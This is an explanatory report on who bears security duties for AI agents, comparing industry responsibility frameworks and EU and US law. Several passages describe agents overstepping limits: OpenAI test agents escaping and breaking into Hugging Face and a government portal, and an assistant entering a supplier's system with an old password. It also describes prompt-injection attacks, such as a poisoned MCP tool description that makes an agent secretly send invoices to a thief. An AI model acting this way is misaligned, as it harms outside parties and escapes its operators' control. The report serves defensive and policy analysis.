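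No Australian authority had investigated the break-in as a crime. The Australian Federal Police told parliament it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to HeadTopics, the agent had not broken any current law. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that AI companies could still choose whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

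### Four gaps and plain mistakes

In some of these cases, no party had a duty to give those affected a timely warning. Nobody had to warn OpenCode's users once Anomaly had decided that the flaw didn't count, and nobody had to tell Services Australia about the agent by a fixed date. Companies can still give warnings out of goodwill, as Pillar did by publishing its findings and OpenAI did by sending its email. But OpenCode's users waited seven weeks after the private report for a warning, and Services Australia waited even longer.

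In other cases, two parties each relied on the other to handle the problem, as MCP's maintainers and many host developers did in the STDIO dispute. The postmark-mcp theft raised the same problem among registries. Each party may be acting reasonably on its assumption, so the gap often stays hidden until an attacker finds it.

Tests by outside specialists carry a similar risk. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI describes other incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. When an outside company runs a test, it may build the environment while the developer supplies the model. Each can then assume the other has made sure the agents can't reach real systems. A written agreement could name who checks this before every run and who can stop the test.

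An owner may also lack the power to act. The maintainers of the open package fixed their code, but they couldn't make Anomaly install the new version. The Security Interest Group can find the right maintainer for a report, but it can't fix anything if that maintainer doesn't respond. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't stop them at their source. Giving these parties more duties would achieve little unless they also gained a way to act, such as a contact at the other company who must answer.

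Lack of information played some part in almost every case. Services Australia owned the portal and could repair it, but it didn't know about the flaw for 12 weeks. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. The leaders of OpenAI's July response lacked facts that their colleagues had seen in June. This gap is usually easy to close, because a party that already has the information only has to pass it on.

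Some failures happened because a party that had the duty, power and information to act correctly made an error, and a clearer division of duties would not have prevented them. Anomaly, for example, used an outdated package even though a repaired version was available and only Anomaly could install it. OpenAI made a similar error when it decided to send news of a government break-in to an inbox for public tips.

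The decision to continue the test on 27 June is harder to classify. It looks like a mistake of judgment, because the staff on call knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the research network in ways nobody had intended, and that was enough to justify stopping. But OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may decide to pause or end an activity in such cases, which suggests that the people who saw the alert may not have been sure the decision was theirs.

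## How do the published responsibility frameworks divide the duties, and do they agree?

Several industry groups and suppliers have published frameworks that assign security duties before anything goes wrong. If the frameworks agreed and people followed them, the building firm's IT contractor would know whom to call about a flaw in the invoice tool, and whoever took the call would know they had to act. Most build on the shared responsibility model of cloud computing, which divides duties between a cloud provider and its customer.

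### The cloud model and why agents strain it

The division depends on what the customer rents, as Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains. Suppose the building firm needs an email system:

- With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents a machine and installs its own mail program. The provider secures the data centre, the network hardware and the machine. The firm secures the operating system and the mail program.
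- With platform as a service (PaaS), it runs its own mail program on a system that the provider maintains, so the provider also secures the operating system.
- With software as a service (SaaS), it subscribes to a finished email service, and the provider secures the mail program too.

In each case, the firm remains responsible for its data, user accounts, settings, and staff's laptops and phones. It usually can't test the provider's part. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) suggests that customers consider independent assessments.

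This division works less well for agents, partly because their actions cross organisations. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI*, an Italian article that compares five sets of guidance, describes a customer copying data from Amazon's cloud to Salesforce. Each provider secures the infrastructure while it holds the data, and the customer is responsible for the decision to copy. With an agent, a model may make that decision after reading a stranger's text. The article also reports that, in one month, 60% of Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents in monitored organisations contacted at least two outside suppliers, and 47% contacted at least three, though organisations that monitor their agents may not be typical.

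SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) makes the same contrast. Cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas SiliconANGLE describes agents as spreading authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

Agents also behave probabilistically. If the firm leaves a cloud folder open to the public, an auditor can find the wrong setting and identify who was responsible for it. But an email assistant with sensible settings may safely handle a thousand invoices containing malicious instructions, then obey the instructions in the next one. This can happen even if the customer configured everything correctly and the provider kept every promise it made.

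Another difficulty is that agents act with delegated authority, so their requests carry valid credentials. TecnoAndroid describes a coding agent that reads a malicious support ticket and then changes a project on GitHub with the developer's own key. GitHub accepts the change unless the project has a rule protecting its main branch, and by default that rule doesn't apply to administrators. Giving each agent its own identity, as Microsoft does, solves only part of the problem. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Microsoft's system attributes risky activity to the user, and an access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover those requests.

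### CoSAI's five layers and eight personas

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS Open. Its governing board approved CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The framework keeps the cloud model's service types but divides an AI system into five layers. It also defines eight types of party, called "personas", that build, supply, run or use the system.

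| Layer | What it covers | Personas | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, legal compliance and use by staff | AI system users; AI system governance | The bookkeeper and the director |
| AI Information | Data, and who may use it | Data provider | The mailbox and its invoices |
| AI Application | The product built on the model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | The email assistant |
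| AI Platform | The services that run the model and the agent | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | The hosting platform |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The company that trained the model |

The central rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party", though other parties can do the work or support it. For plugins and data connections, for example, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and the customer's organisation responsible for the work. The email assistant's developer would therefore be accountable for the connection to the invoice tool, even though the firm's contractor chose the tool. The rule is useful because the developer could no longer assume that someone else had checked.

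CoSAI does not follow the rule everywhere. When an agent on a PaaS platform retrieves a document, accountability for the document is "shared". For rented infrastructure, one matrix marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The framework defines the first label to mean that the customer is fully accountable, and the second to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer.

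The rule also fails for the most independent agents, as TecnoAndroid points out. CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions in several domains, with people reviewing those decisions afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is accountable for the agent's actions. At L2, where a person approves the agent's plan, and L3, where a person monitors it, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, the developer and the agentic provider have "shared accountability".

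Moving accountability to the developer at L2 makes sense, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. But the levels depend on settings that users can change. If the bookkeeper clicks "don't ask again", her assistant may move from L2 to L3 or L4, which could change who is accountable without any of the companies noticing. CoSAI asks organisations to record the level of every agent at L3 or above and review it each quarter, but a change could go unnoticed between reviews.

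### One leak with four accountable parties

In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable:

- the model provider, for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses;
- the platform provider, for protections that limit the damage, such as isolating customers from one another;
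- the application developer, for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data;
- the deploying organisation, for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and maintaining incident procedures.

This division helps with repairs because neither party can blame the leak entirely on the other. The model provider has a weakness in its model to reduce and document, and the application developer should have restricted access to the data whatever the model did.

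Suppose the leak costs the people in the database $100,000. All four parties may have fallen short, but CoSAI's framework doesn't say how much each should pay. It can name one accountable party per component only because it divides the system into components, while the victims suffer a single loss that involved all of them. CoSAI leaves liability and enforcement to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to cover remedies in their contracts with suppliers, but the people whose data leaked aren't parties to those contracts.

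The framework is also vague about who acts first. Presumably the deploying organisation should, because it maintains the incident procedures. But the framework also includes sample prompts that readers can give to a language model to produce documents for their own case, and one describes this same attack and asks who owns detection, containment and the later stages of the response. This leaves the reader's AI system to answer the question that matters most in the first hour. A simpler rule would be that whoever can cut off access fastest does so, and the parties discuss fault later. Here the deploying organisation could probably disconnect the database in minutes, long before anyone had improved the model.

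CoSAI's announcement (2026) gives a second example, an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for limits on what the agent can agree to, and the organisation for the business rules. If the agent accepts terms without authority, CoSAI says the organisation should have decided before deployment who would be responsible for that failure. That is good advice, but it leaves the decision to the parties.

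### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, lists 247 control objectives, which are security results an organisation should achieve. Its AI Controls Matrix distributes them across five supply-chain roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. According to the abstract of its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released on 22 June 2026, the matrix doesn't fully cover agents that work autonomously, keep memories, delegate to sub-agents and use other organisations' tools.

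Agent 3SRM therefore maps the matrix's assignments onto ten layers of an agent system and identifies the gaps. The abstract of a companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), divides the layers into three groups. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

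The model's main addition is the Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". In the invoice example, the owner would most naturally be the building firm, because it put the assistant to use. If a supplier's bank details leaked, the firm couldn't shift accountability to the contractor or the tool's author.

Naming one Agent Owner works best for harm to outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the victims needed one organisation that was obliged to stop the agent, explain what it had done and hand over the records, rather than a list of components and their owners. OpenAI would be the Agent Owner in both cases, whatever weaknesses its suppliers or the victims had in their own systems.

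The principle is harder on a small firm whose agent is the victim. A business that installed postmark-mcp would have to answer for the theft of its customers' emails, although it had no practical way to read the code. The abstract doesn't mention a right to recover the cost from whoever caused the harm. If the building firm's assistant delegates a task to the accounting company's agent, each agent presumably has an owner, and someone has to decide which owner answers for the combined result. According to the abstract, Agent 3SRM defines accountability chains for sub-agents, but the abstract doesn't give their terms.

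### The Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief lists roles instead of drawing up a matrix. It gives model developers and deployers the tasks described in earlier sections. It also lists "tooling and harness providers", defined as entities that supply tools or harnesses for others to integrate, but gives them no security tasks. The invoice tool's author falls into this group and so has no security duties under the brief.

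The word "deployer" is also ambiguous. The Forum uses it for those who serve an agent to users, which could mean the building firm or the company that sells the firm its assistant. Each could conclude that the Forum's list of deployer controls was meant for the other.

Microsoft's responsibility framework for AI has three layers: the platform that provides the model, the application built on it, and staff's use of that application. Microsoft says security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task, and advises organisations to start with SaaS products because these leave them the least to secure. For its own SaaS products, such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including safety systems and the governance of plugins. With IaaS, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and customers secure their own models, data and applications.

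On prompt injection, however, Microsoft says that customers "remain accountable" for reducing the risk. That conflicts with CoSAI, which holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility. It is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's promise about Copilot's safety systems. If Copilot obeyed a hidden instruction, the customer could find one Microsoft page assigning responsibility to Microsoft and another assigning it to the customer.

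Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario similar to the invoice example. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents, and connects it to an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The manager in charge approves the server without a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the tool's description to include an instruction for the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and send a summary with its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent gives a normal answer but also sends the summary to a thief without the analyst's knowledge.

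Microsoft says the vulnerability lies in the trust boundary between the systems, not in any one of them. Yet almost all its recommendations are for the finance team's organisation, which it says should keep an allowlist, switch off tools the agent doesn't need, review every change to a tool's description and require approval for high-impact actions. These precautions are sensible, and Microsoft sells products for many of them. But in the scenario, the new description takes effect because the configuration doesn't require fresh approval, and Microsoft could make that approval the default for every Copilot Studio customer.

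### The invoice tool under each framework

The table applies the four frameworks to the building firm, with the firm as the Agent Owner. The entries for Agent 3SRM are based on its abstract, which covers accountability for an agent's actions but not how individual tasks are divided.

| Duty | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | Frontier Model Forum | Microsoft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the tool | Assistant's developer answers; firm does the work | Firm answers | No named party, though some developers keep directories of vetted tools | Firm; Microsoft for plugins in Copilot | Conflict |
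| Limit permissions | Firm decides the limits; assistant's developer builds them | Firm answers | Deployer and user | Firm | Broad agreement |
| Resist injection | Model provider for the model; assistant's developer for other safeguards | Firm answers for what a hijacked agent does | Model developer and deployer | Firm; Microsoft for platform safeguards | Conflict |
| Log | Platform supplies log controls; firm decides how long to keep logs | Firm answers | Deployer | Firm | Broad agreement |
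| Revoke | Assistant's developer builds a way to stop the agent; firm decides when to use it | Firm answers | User | Firm | Agreement on the firm's own agent; silence on the tool's other users |
| Notify | Model and platform providers, each for its own part | Unclear | No named party | No named party | Mostly silence |

The frameworks agree most where the deployer clearly has control. Only the building firm can say which folders the assistant needs, so all four frameworks give the firm at least part of that decision. Even there, CoSAI adds that the assistant's developer must build the limits that put the firm's decision into effect.

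The frameworks disagree about vetting and injection, where several parties could act and the work is expensive. The other guidance that TecnoAndroid compares doesn't resolve this. Amazon Web Services gives final responsibility for an agent's behaviour and permissions to whoever assembles the system. Anthropic describes four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) but has no formal table of duties, and it regards authentication and permissions between agents as an open problem. Only two of the five sets of guidance specify who owns an agent's identity, and they divide that ownership differently.

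The row on notification has the most serious gap. If the invoice tool turns malicious, CoSAI expects users to report anomalies, model providers to disclose flaws in their models and platforms to announce their own incidents. None of these duties requires anyone to warn the other firms that installed the tool, although the victims of postmark-mcp and the users of OpenCode needed that warning.

### Protocol designers, registries and tool authors

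No framework gives a protocol designer or a public registry a duty in any row of the table. None of the Cloud Security Alliance's five roles clearly describes either one. CoSAI comes closest by listing a "tool catalog" and "communication protocols" among what an agent platform provider supplies. That description could fit a company with its own closed marketplace, but it doesn't fit the MCP maintainers, because they don't run the bookkeeper's assistant. For threats such as poisoned tools and confused deputies, CoSAI refers readers to a separate paper on MCP security and tells them to check its assignments against the threats listed there.

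The Frontier Model Forum does discuss protocols, and says that the security of MCP's access controls ultimately depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". This describes the current design accurately, but it doesn't say what the protocol's designers should guarantee. The Forum also mentions directories of vetted tools, with a sandbox for testing anything from outside them. It describes these as practices of some developers, and doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping such a directory or removing bad tools from it.

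These omissions probably come from the cloud model, which describes the relationship between a buyer and a seller. The building firm pays for its email assistant and can read the contract, but it has no comparable contract with the MCP maintainers or the official registry, and may not know that either exists. A framework that divides duties between providers and customers therefore tends to leave out people who give their work away, even when many products depend on it.

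Tool authors are almost as hard to place. CoSAI has a persona for companies that supply agent frameworks but none that clearly fits someone who publishes a small invoice server. Its accountable developer has to answer for the connection to that server, but the author, who could fix the flaw, has no stated duty to do so. Outsiders fit even less well. The supplier whose system the assistant entered with an old password matches none of the eight personas, and the framework doesn't clearly require anyone to tell that supplier what happened.

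### Suppliers as authors

Suppliers did most of the work on these frameworks. Staff of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell helped write or review CoSAI's framework, and the chairs of its technical committee come from Anthropic and IBM. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that sell AI models, and Microsoft wrote its responsibility model for its own customers. The suppliers' interests probably affected how the frameworks divide the duties.

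One reply is that suppliers know where the controls are, and that CoSAI's members accepted a duty they could have avoided when they made model providers accountable for susceptibility to prompt injection. Assigning duties to deployers also has support outside the industry's own documents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous participant gave deployers the main responsibility for privacy and security, reasoning that model and infrastructure providers know little about a user's purpose or consent. This is one participant's comment, not the study's finding. The reasoning is sound for permissions but much weaker for injection, where the provider knows more than the deployer.

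Checking who is missing is a better test of bias. Small deployers, independent tool authors and people harmed by other people's agents don't appear among the organisations CoSAI lists, though some contributors give no employer. Their absence shows in CoSAI's plan for adopters, which calls for a governance committee with one sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. A bank could easily fill these six roles, but at the building firm the director, the bookkeeper and the contractor would each have to take two.

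### Tables that bind no one

None of the four frameworks is law, and CoSAI's document is not a formal OASIS standard. A model provider can ignore it without penalty. Buyers can, however, write the tables into contracts, which CoSAI's plan recommends doing in the first month after a 30-day assessment. The plan also lists evidence to demand from suppliers, such as adversarial test results from model providers and, from agentic providers, documents on how to stop an agent.

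A large customer can insist on these terms, but the building firm has to accept the email assistant's standard contract or choose another product. The firm might still benefit if large customers persuaded the developer to improve the product for everyone, though terms that apply only to the bank wouldn't help the bookkeeper.

Independent assessment would reach further, because thousands of buyers can use one assessor's report. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the Alliance is adding an annex on catastrophic risks to its AI Controls Matrix, with controls that assessors can test in working systems. It planned to develop the tests by the end of 2026 and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. The annex may not cover an ordinary malicious invoice tool, and companies could still decline an assessment,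 but they would find a failed test much harder to explain away than an unfilled row in a table.

### When "shared" means "the customer's"

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an article from a security company, says that AI vendors almost always answered its researchers' reports with "It's not our problem". The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as outside their security programmes. TecnoAndroid reports that Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, similarly calls the use of MCP clients with its products the customer's choice. According to SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, Microsoft supplies monitoring and controls for managing agents, and the customer is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne finds this division reasonable but advises customers not to treat it as settled.

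Cloud computing shows that a division of duties can leave customers with nearly all the blame. McAfee (2020) quoted a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2023, customers would be at fault for at least 99% of cloud security failures. McAfee used the forecast to sell a security product, and the figure depends on what counts as fault. If customers are responsible for every setting, any leak caused by a confusing default is their fault by definition.

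In *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model*, Trent (2026) accepts that customers own their configuration, identities and data, but objects that cloud services are so complicated that even competent teams struggle to configure them safely. After a breach, the provider can cite the division of duties while the customer pays for the repair, and the provider still has more reason to pursue growth than safer defaults. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws a more general lesson from earlier software, that moving risk management to end users can undermine it when they lack practical control.

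Suppliers have good reason to leave some duties to customers. As TecnoAndroid explains, an AI laboratory can't tell whether an agent that deletes files from Google Drive is attacking a company or tidying up for it. The customer knows, and so should decide which deletions to allow. *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025), Australian government guidance for cloud customers, likewise warns executives that they "can't outsource risk".

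But the customer who bears a risk may not be the party best able to reduce it. For example, the assistant's developer is better placed than the building firm to detect a changed tool description.

### Whether adoption changes anything

CoSAI lists many benefits of its framework, including fewer blind spots, faster responses from vendors and an end to finger-pointing during incidents, but gives no data for any of them. No published study appears to compare organisations that use one of these frameworks with organisations that don't. Both CoSAI's framework and Agent 3SRM date from mid-2026, so there has been little time for one.

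The cloud model is much older, but it is hard to tell from its history whether dividing duties this way reduces breaches. Companies adopted it while cloud providers were also improving their defaults, monitoring and security tools, so any fall in breaches could have come from those improvements.

Under CoSAI's plan, adopters are supposed to run practice incidents and record baseline measurements in the third month of implementation. They could use these exercises as a modest test by timing how long it takes to find the person who can disconnect a tool and to warn every affected customer, then repeating the exercise a year later. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a break-in it had already recorded, so even a crude measurement could show a large improvement.

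## What does the law already require of each party?

Unlike the published frameworks, statutes are binding. Three European Union laws could apply to the companies behind an agent, though many of the duties they impose start only in late 2027. The United States has no general statute on agent security, so victims there depend mostly on older rules about negligence, contracts and hacking. Judges now have to apply those rules to software that chooses its own steps.

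### Three European laws and their dates

The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or model and supply it under their own name, from deployers, which are organisations that use a system in their work. The heaviest duties concern high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Regulators enforce both laws and can act before anyone suffers harm. The Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

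| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: products placed on the market after this date |
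| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, delayed the start of the hiring rules from August 2026 to December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

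The next table shows what the law probably requires of each party. No court appears to have applied these laws to a tool server, a registry of agent tools or an agent protocol, so most entries are untested readings of the texts.

| Party | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Covered | Probably covered if customers download the model; unclear if they use it online | Probably covered |
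| Developer of the host application | Covered as a provider, with few duties outside high-risk uses | Covered if users install the application | Covered |
| Deployer | Mainly covered for high-risk uses | Not covered as a user | Not covered unless it substantially modifies the product |
| Author of a free, open-source tool server | Mostly exempt | Exempt outside commercial activity | Exempt outside commercial activity |
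| Public registry | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Protocol foundation | Probably not covered | Light duties for the official code | Probably exempt |

### Model providers

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. These providers have had to evaluate their models since August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

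None of this clearly obliges a provider to protect the bookkeeper's mailbox. The cybersecurity duty is to protect the model itself, for example from thieves who would copy it. The duty to reduce systemic risks might cover a prompt injection that could hijack thousands of assistants at once, but the theft of one mailbox is too small to count as a systemic risk.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The definitions and exclusions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text. It is unclear whether OpenAI's test became a real-world one when its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

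### Host applications and deployers

The company that sells the email assistant is its provider under the AI Act. Filing invoices isn't a high-risk use, so the company has few duties for now. Transparency rules have applied since August, as FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, reminded its members. If the assistant writes to suppliers by itself, the company may have to make sure the suppliers know they are dealing with an AI system.

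Suppose the building firm starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. If it was sold for office work, the firm has arguably changed the assistant's intended purpose. Under Article 25, whoever makes a system high-risk in this way takes over the provider's duties, which include managing risks, writing technical documentation and securing the system against attack.

The original provider must normally help the firm that builds on its system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus changes, lists technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing as part of this help. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the assistant's terms could therefore leave the firm with a provider's duties and no right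 to help.

A deployer that uses a high-risk system as its provider intended has lighter duties. From December 2027 it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act exempts people who use AI only in their private lives.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires more of the assistant's developer if users install the program. From December 2027, a manufacturer must ship its product with secure default settings, take care when using other people's components, including open-source ones, and report any flaw it finds in a component to that component's maintainers. In the STDIO dispute, these rules would have made the developers of host applications responsible for how they used MCP's official code, much as Anthropic argued they should be.

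The law already requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. The flaw that OpenCode quietly fixed in September probably didn't trigger this duty, since nobody had reported an attack that used it. From December 2027, a manufacturer must also publish information about a flaw once a fix is available, which would rule out most quiet fixes to commercial products.

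The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an assistant that runs entirely in a web browser. The Act covers a manufacturer's online services when an installed product needs them to work, but not ordinary websites or cloud services. The same applies to many remote tool servers, though other EU security law covers some cloud companies.

### Tool authors, registries and protocol foundations

The invoice tool probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act, because it only moves the messages the assistant selects and doesn't infer from its input how to produce outputs, as the Act's definition requires. Article 25(4) can still apply to its author. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its tools, models or services, covering the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*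 (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the rule covers suppliers as well as the operators of high-risk systems.

Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to document their work. The exemption depends on the licence rather than the supplier's size, so it could cover a large payment company's open-source server but not a closed-source server that a hobbyist gives away. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, even those with open weights.

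The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a tool whose author earns nothing from it. But a payment company that publishes a free server to attract customers to its paid service probably counts as a manufacturer. Stein's data suggest that the Act would cover the servers people use most, but not the many small ones.

According to a recital to the same Act, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. This should exclude the MCP Registry, which doesn't even hold the code. A company that sells access to a marketplace of tools looks more like a distributor, which has to check certain documents and report vulnerabilities to the manufacturer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. A host that ignores a clear report can lose its protection from liability, so a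 registry faces more legal risk from ignoring a warning than from failing to notice a malicious tool.

A protocol foundation fits the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of an open-source software steward, an organisation that supports free software meant for commercial use. For MCP, the steward would probably be the Agentic AI Foundation or its parent, the Linux Foundation. From December 2027 a steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws in the software it helps to develop, but regulators can't fine it. These duties apply to the SDKs because the specification is only a document. They might not cover a dangerous rule in the specification until somebody implements it in code.

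Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists similar exemptions in four articles of the AI Act. These exemptions protect volunteers, but they also let companies move shared code into a foundation with lighter duties than their own. The companies remain responsible for the products they build from that code.

### Compensation under European law

Under the Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. For example, if an agent deletes someone's family photographs, its maker may have to pay to recover them, but a company can't claim under the Directive if an agent empties its bank account.

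A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim who can't examine the software. The manufacturer can't use a hacker's exploitation of the defect to reduce its liability, and it can't exclude that liability in its terms.

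Liability is harder to assign for tools from other companies. A manufacturer is liable for components within its control, including free software that it builds into its product. But according to a recital, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid it. A host that lets users connect any MCP server would therefore probably not be liable for the one the IT contractor found. If the host offered that server in its own marketplace and installed it with one click, it would be harder to argue that the user alone was responsible for the connection.

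Data protection law gives the firm's suppliers a more direct remedy. If personal data leaks from the mailbox, the firm normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours and warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. Those people can claim compensation from the firm, which is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

### When a deployer must answer for its agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. If a building firm's bookkeeper orders timber with the director's permission, the firm has to pay for it. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person. American courts generally treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and state laws on electronic transactions recognise contracts that programs make without human review. The firm will therefore usually have to pay if its AI assistant orders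 the timber.

The law is less clear when a hidden instruction caused the order. A court might hold the firm to the order because the seller had no reason to be suspicious. Or it might compare the order to one with a forged signature, which normally doesn't bind the person whose name was forged. Tang and Saadé conclude that agency, product liability and contract law offer "only partial guidance" for agents, and suggest that authorisation should be revocable and depend on how an agent behaves.

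The best-known decision about a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

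The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Rivers found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

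The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave a wrong answer without being attacked. It also didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. Air Canada mentioned its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. Still, a court would probably reject the building firm's argument if it told a supplier that its email assistant was responsible for its own messages.

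### Negligence and disclaimers

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their loss. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) expected agents to make several negligence concepts, including foreseeability, harder to apply. But companies have published so many warnings about prompt injection that a developer could hardly call an ordinary attack unforeseeable. It is harder to say what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. Courts often consider industry practice when deciding this, so CoSAI's tables could become evidence.

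The type of loss can also defeat a claim. Courts in the United States, England and elsewhere often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship. If an agent damages a firm's machine, the firm has an ordinary negligence claim, but if the agent sends the firm's money to a thief, the firm may have to rely on its contracts.

Those contracts often favour the supplier. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the building firm pays $600 a year for the assistant, it could recover only $600 of a $50,000 theft. Open-source licences usually exclude liability, and the MCP Registry offers its data "as is". British courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, while American courts usually enforce clear limits between businesses, except in cases such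 as fraud.

A disclaimer generally protects a company only against people who agreed to it, and the supplier whose system the assistant entered never accepted the terms set by the assistant's developer. A US registry has an additional defence, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims about content that others provide. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied section 230 to claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in Apple's App Store. A registry would probably raise the same defence if sued over a malicious tool.

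### Amazon v. Perplexity

When the assistant used an old password to enter a supplier's system, somebody may also have broken a hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and some victims can sue under it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may shut out another company's service even if users willingly gave that service their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

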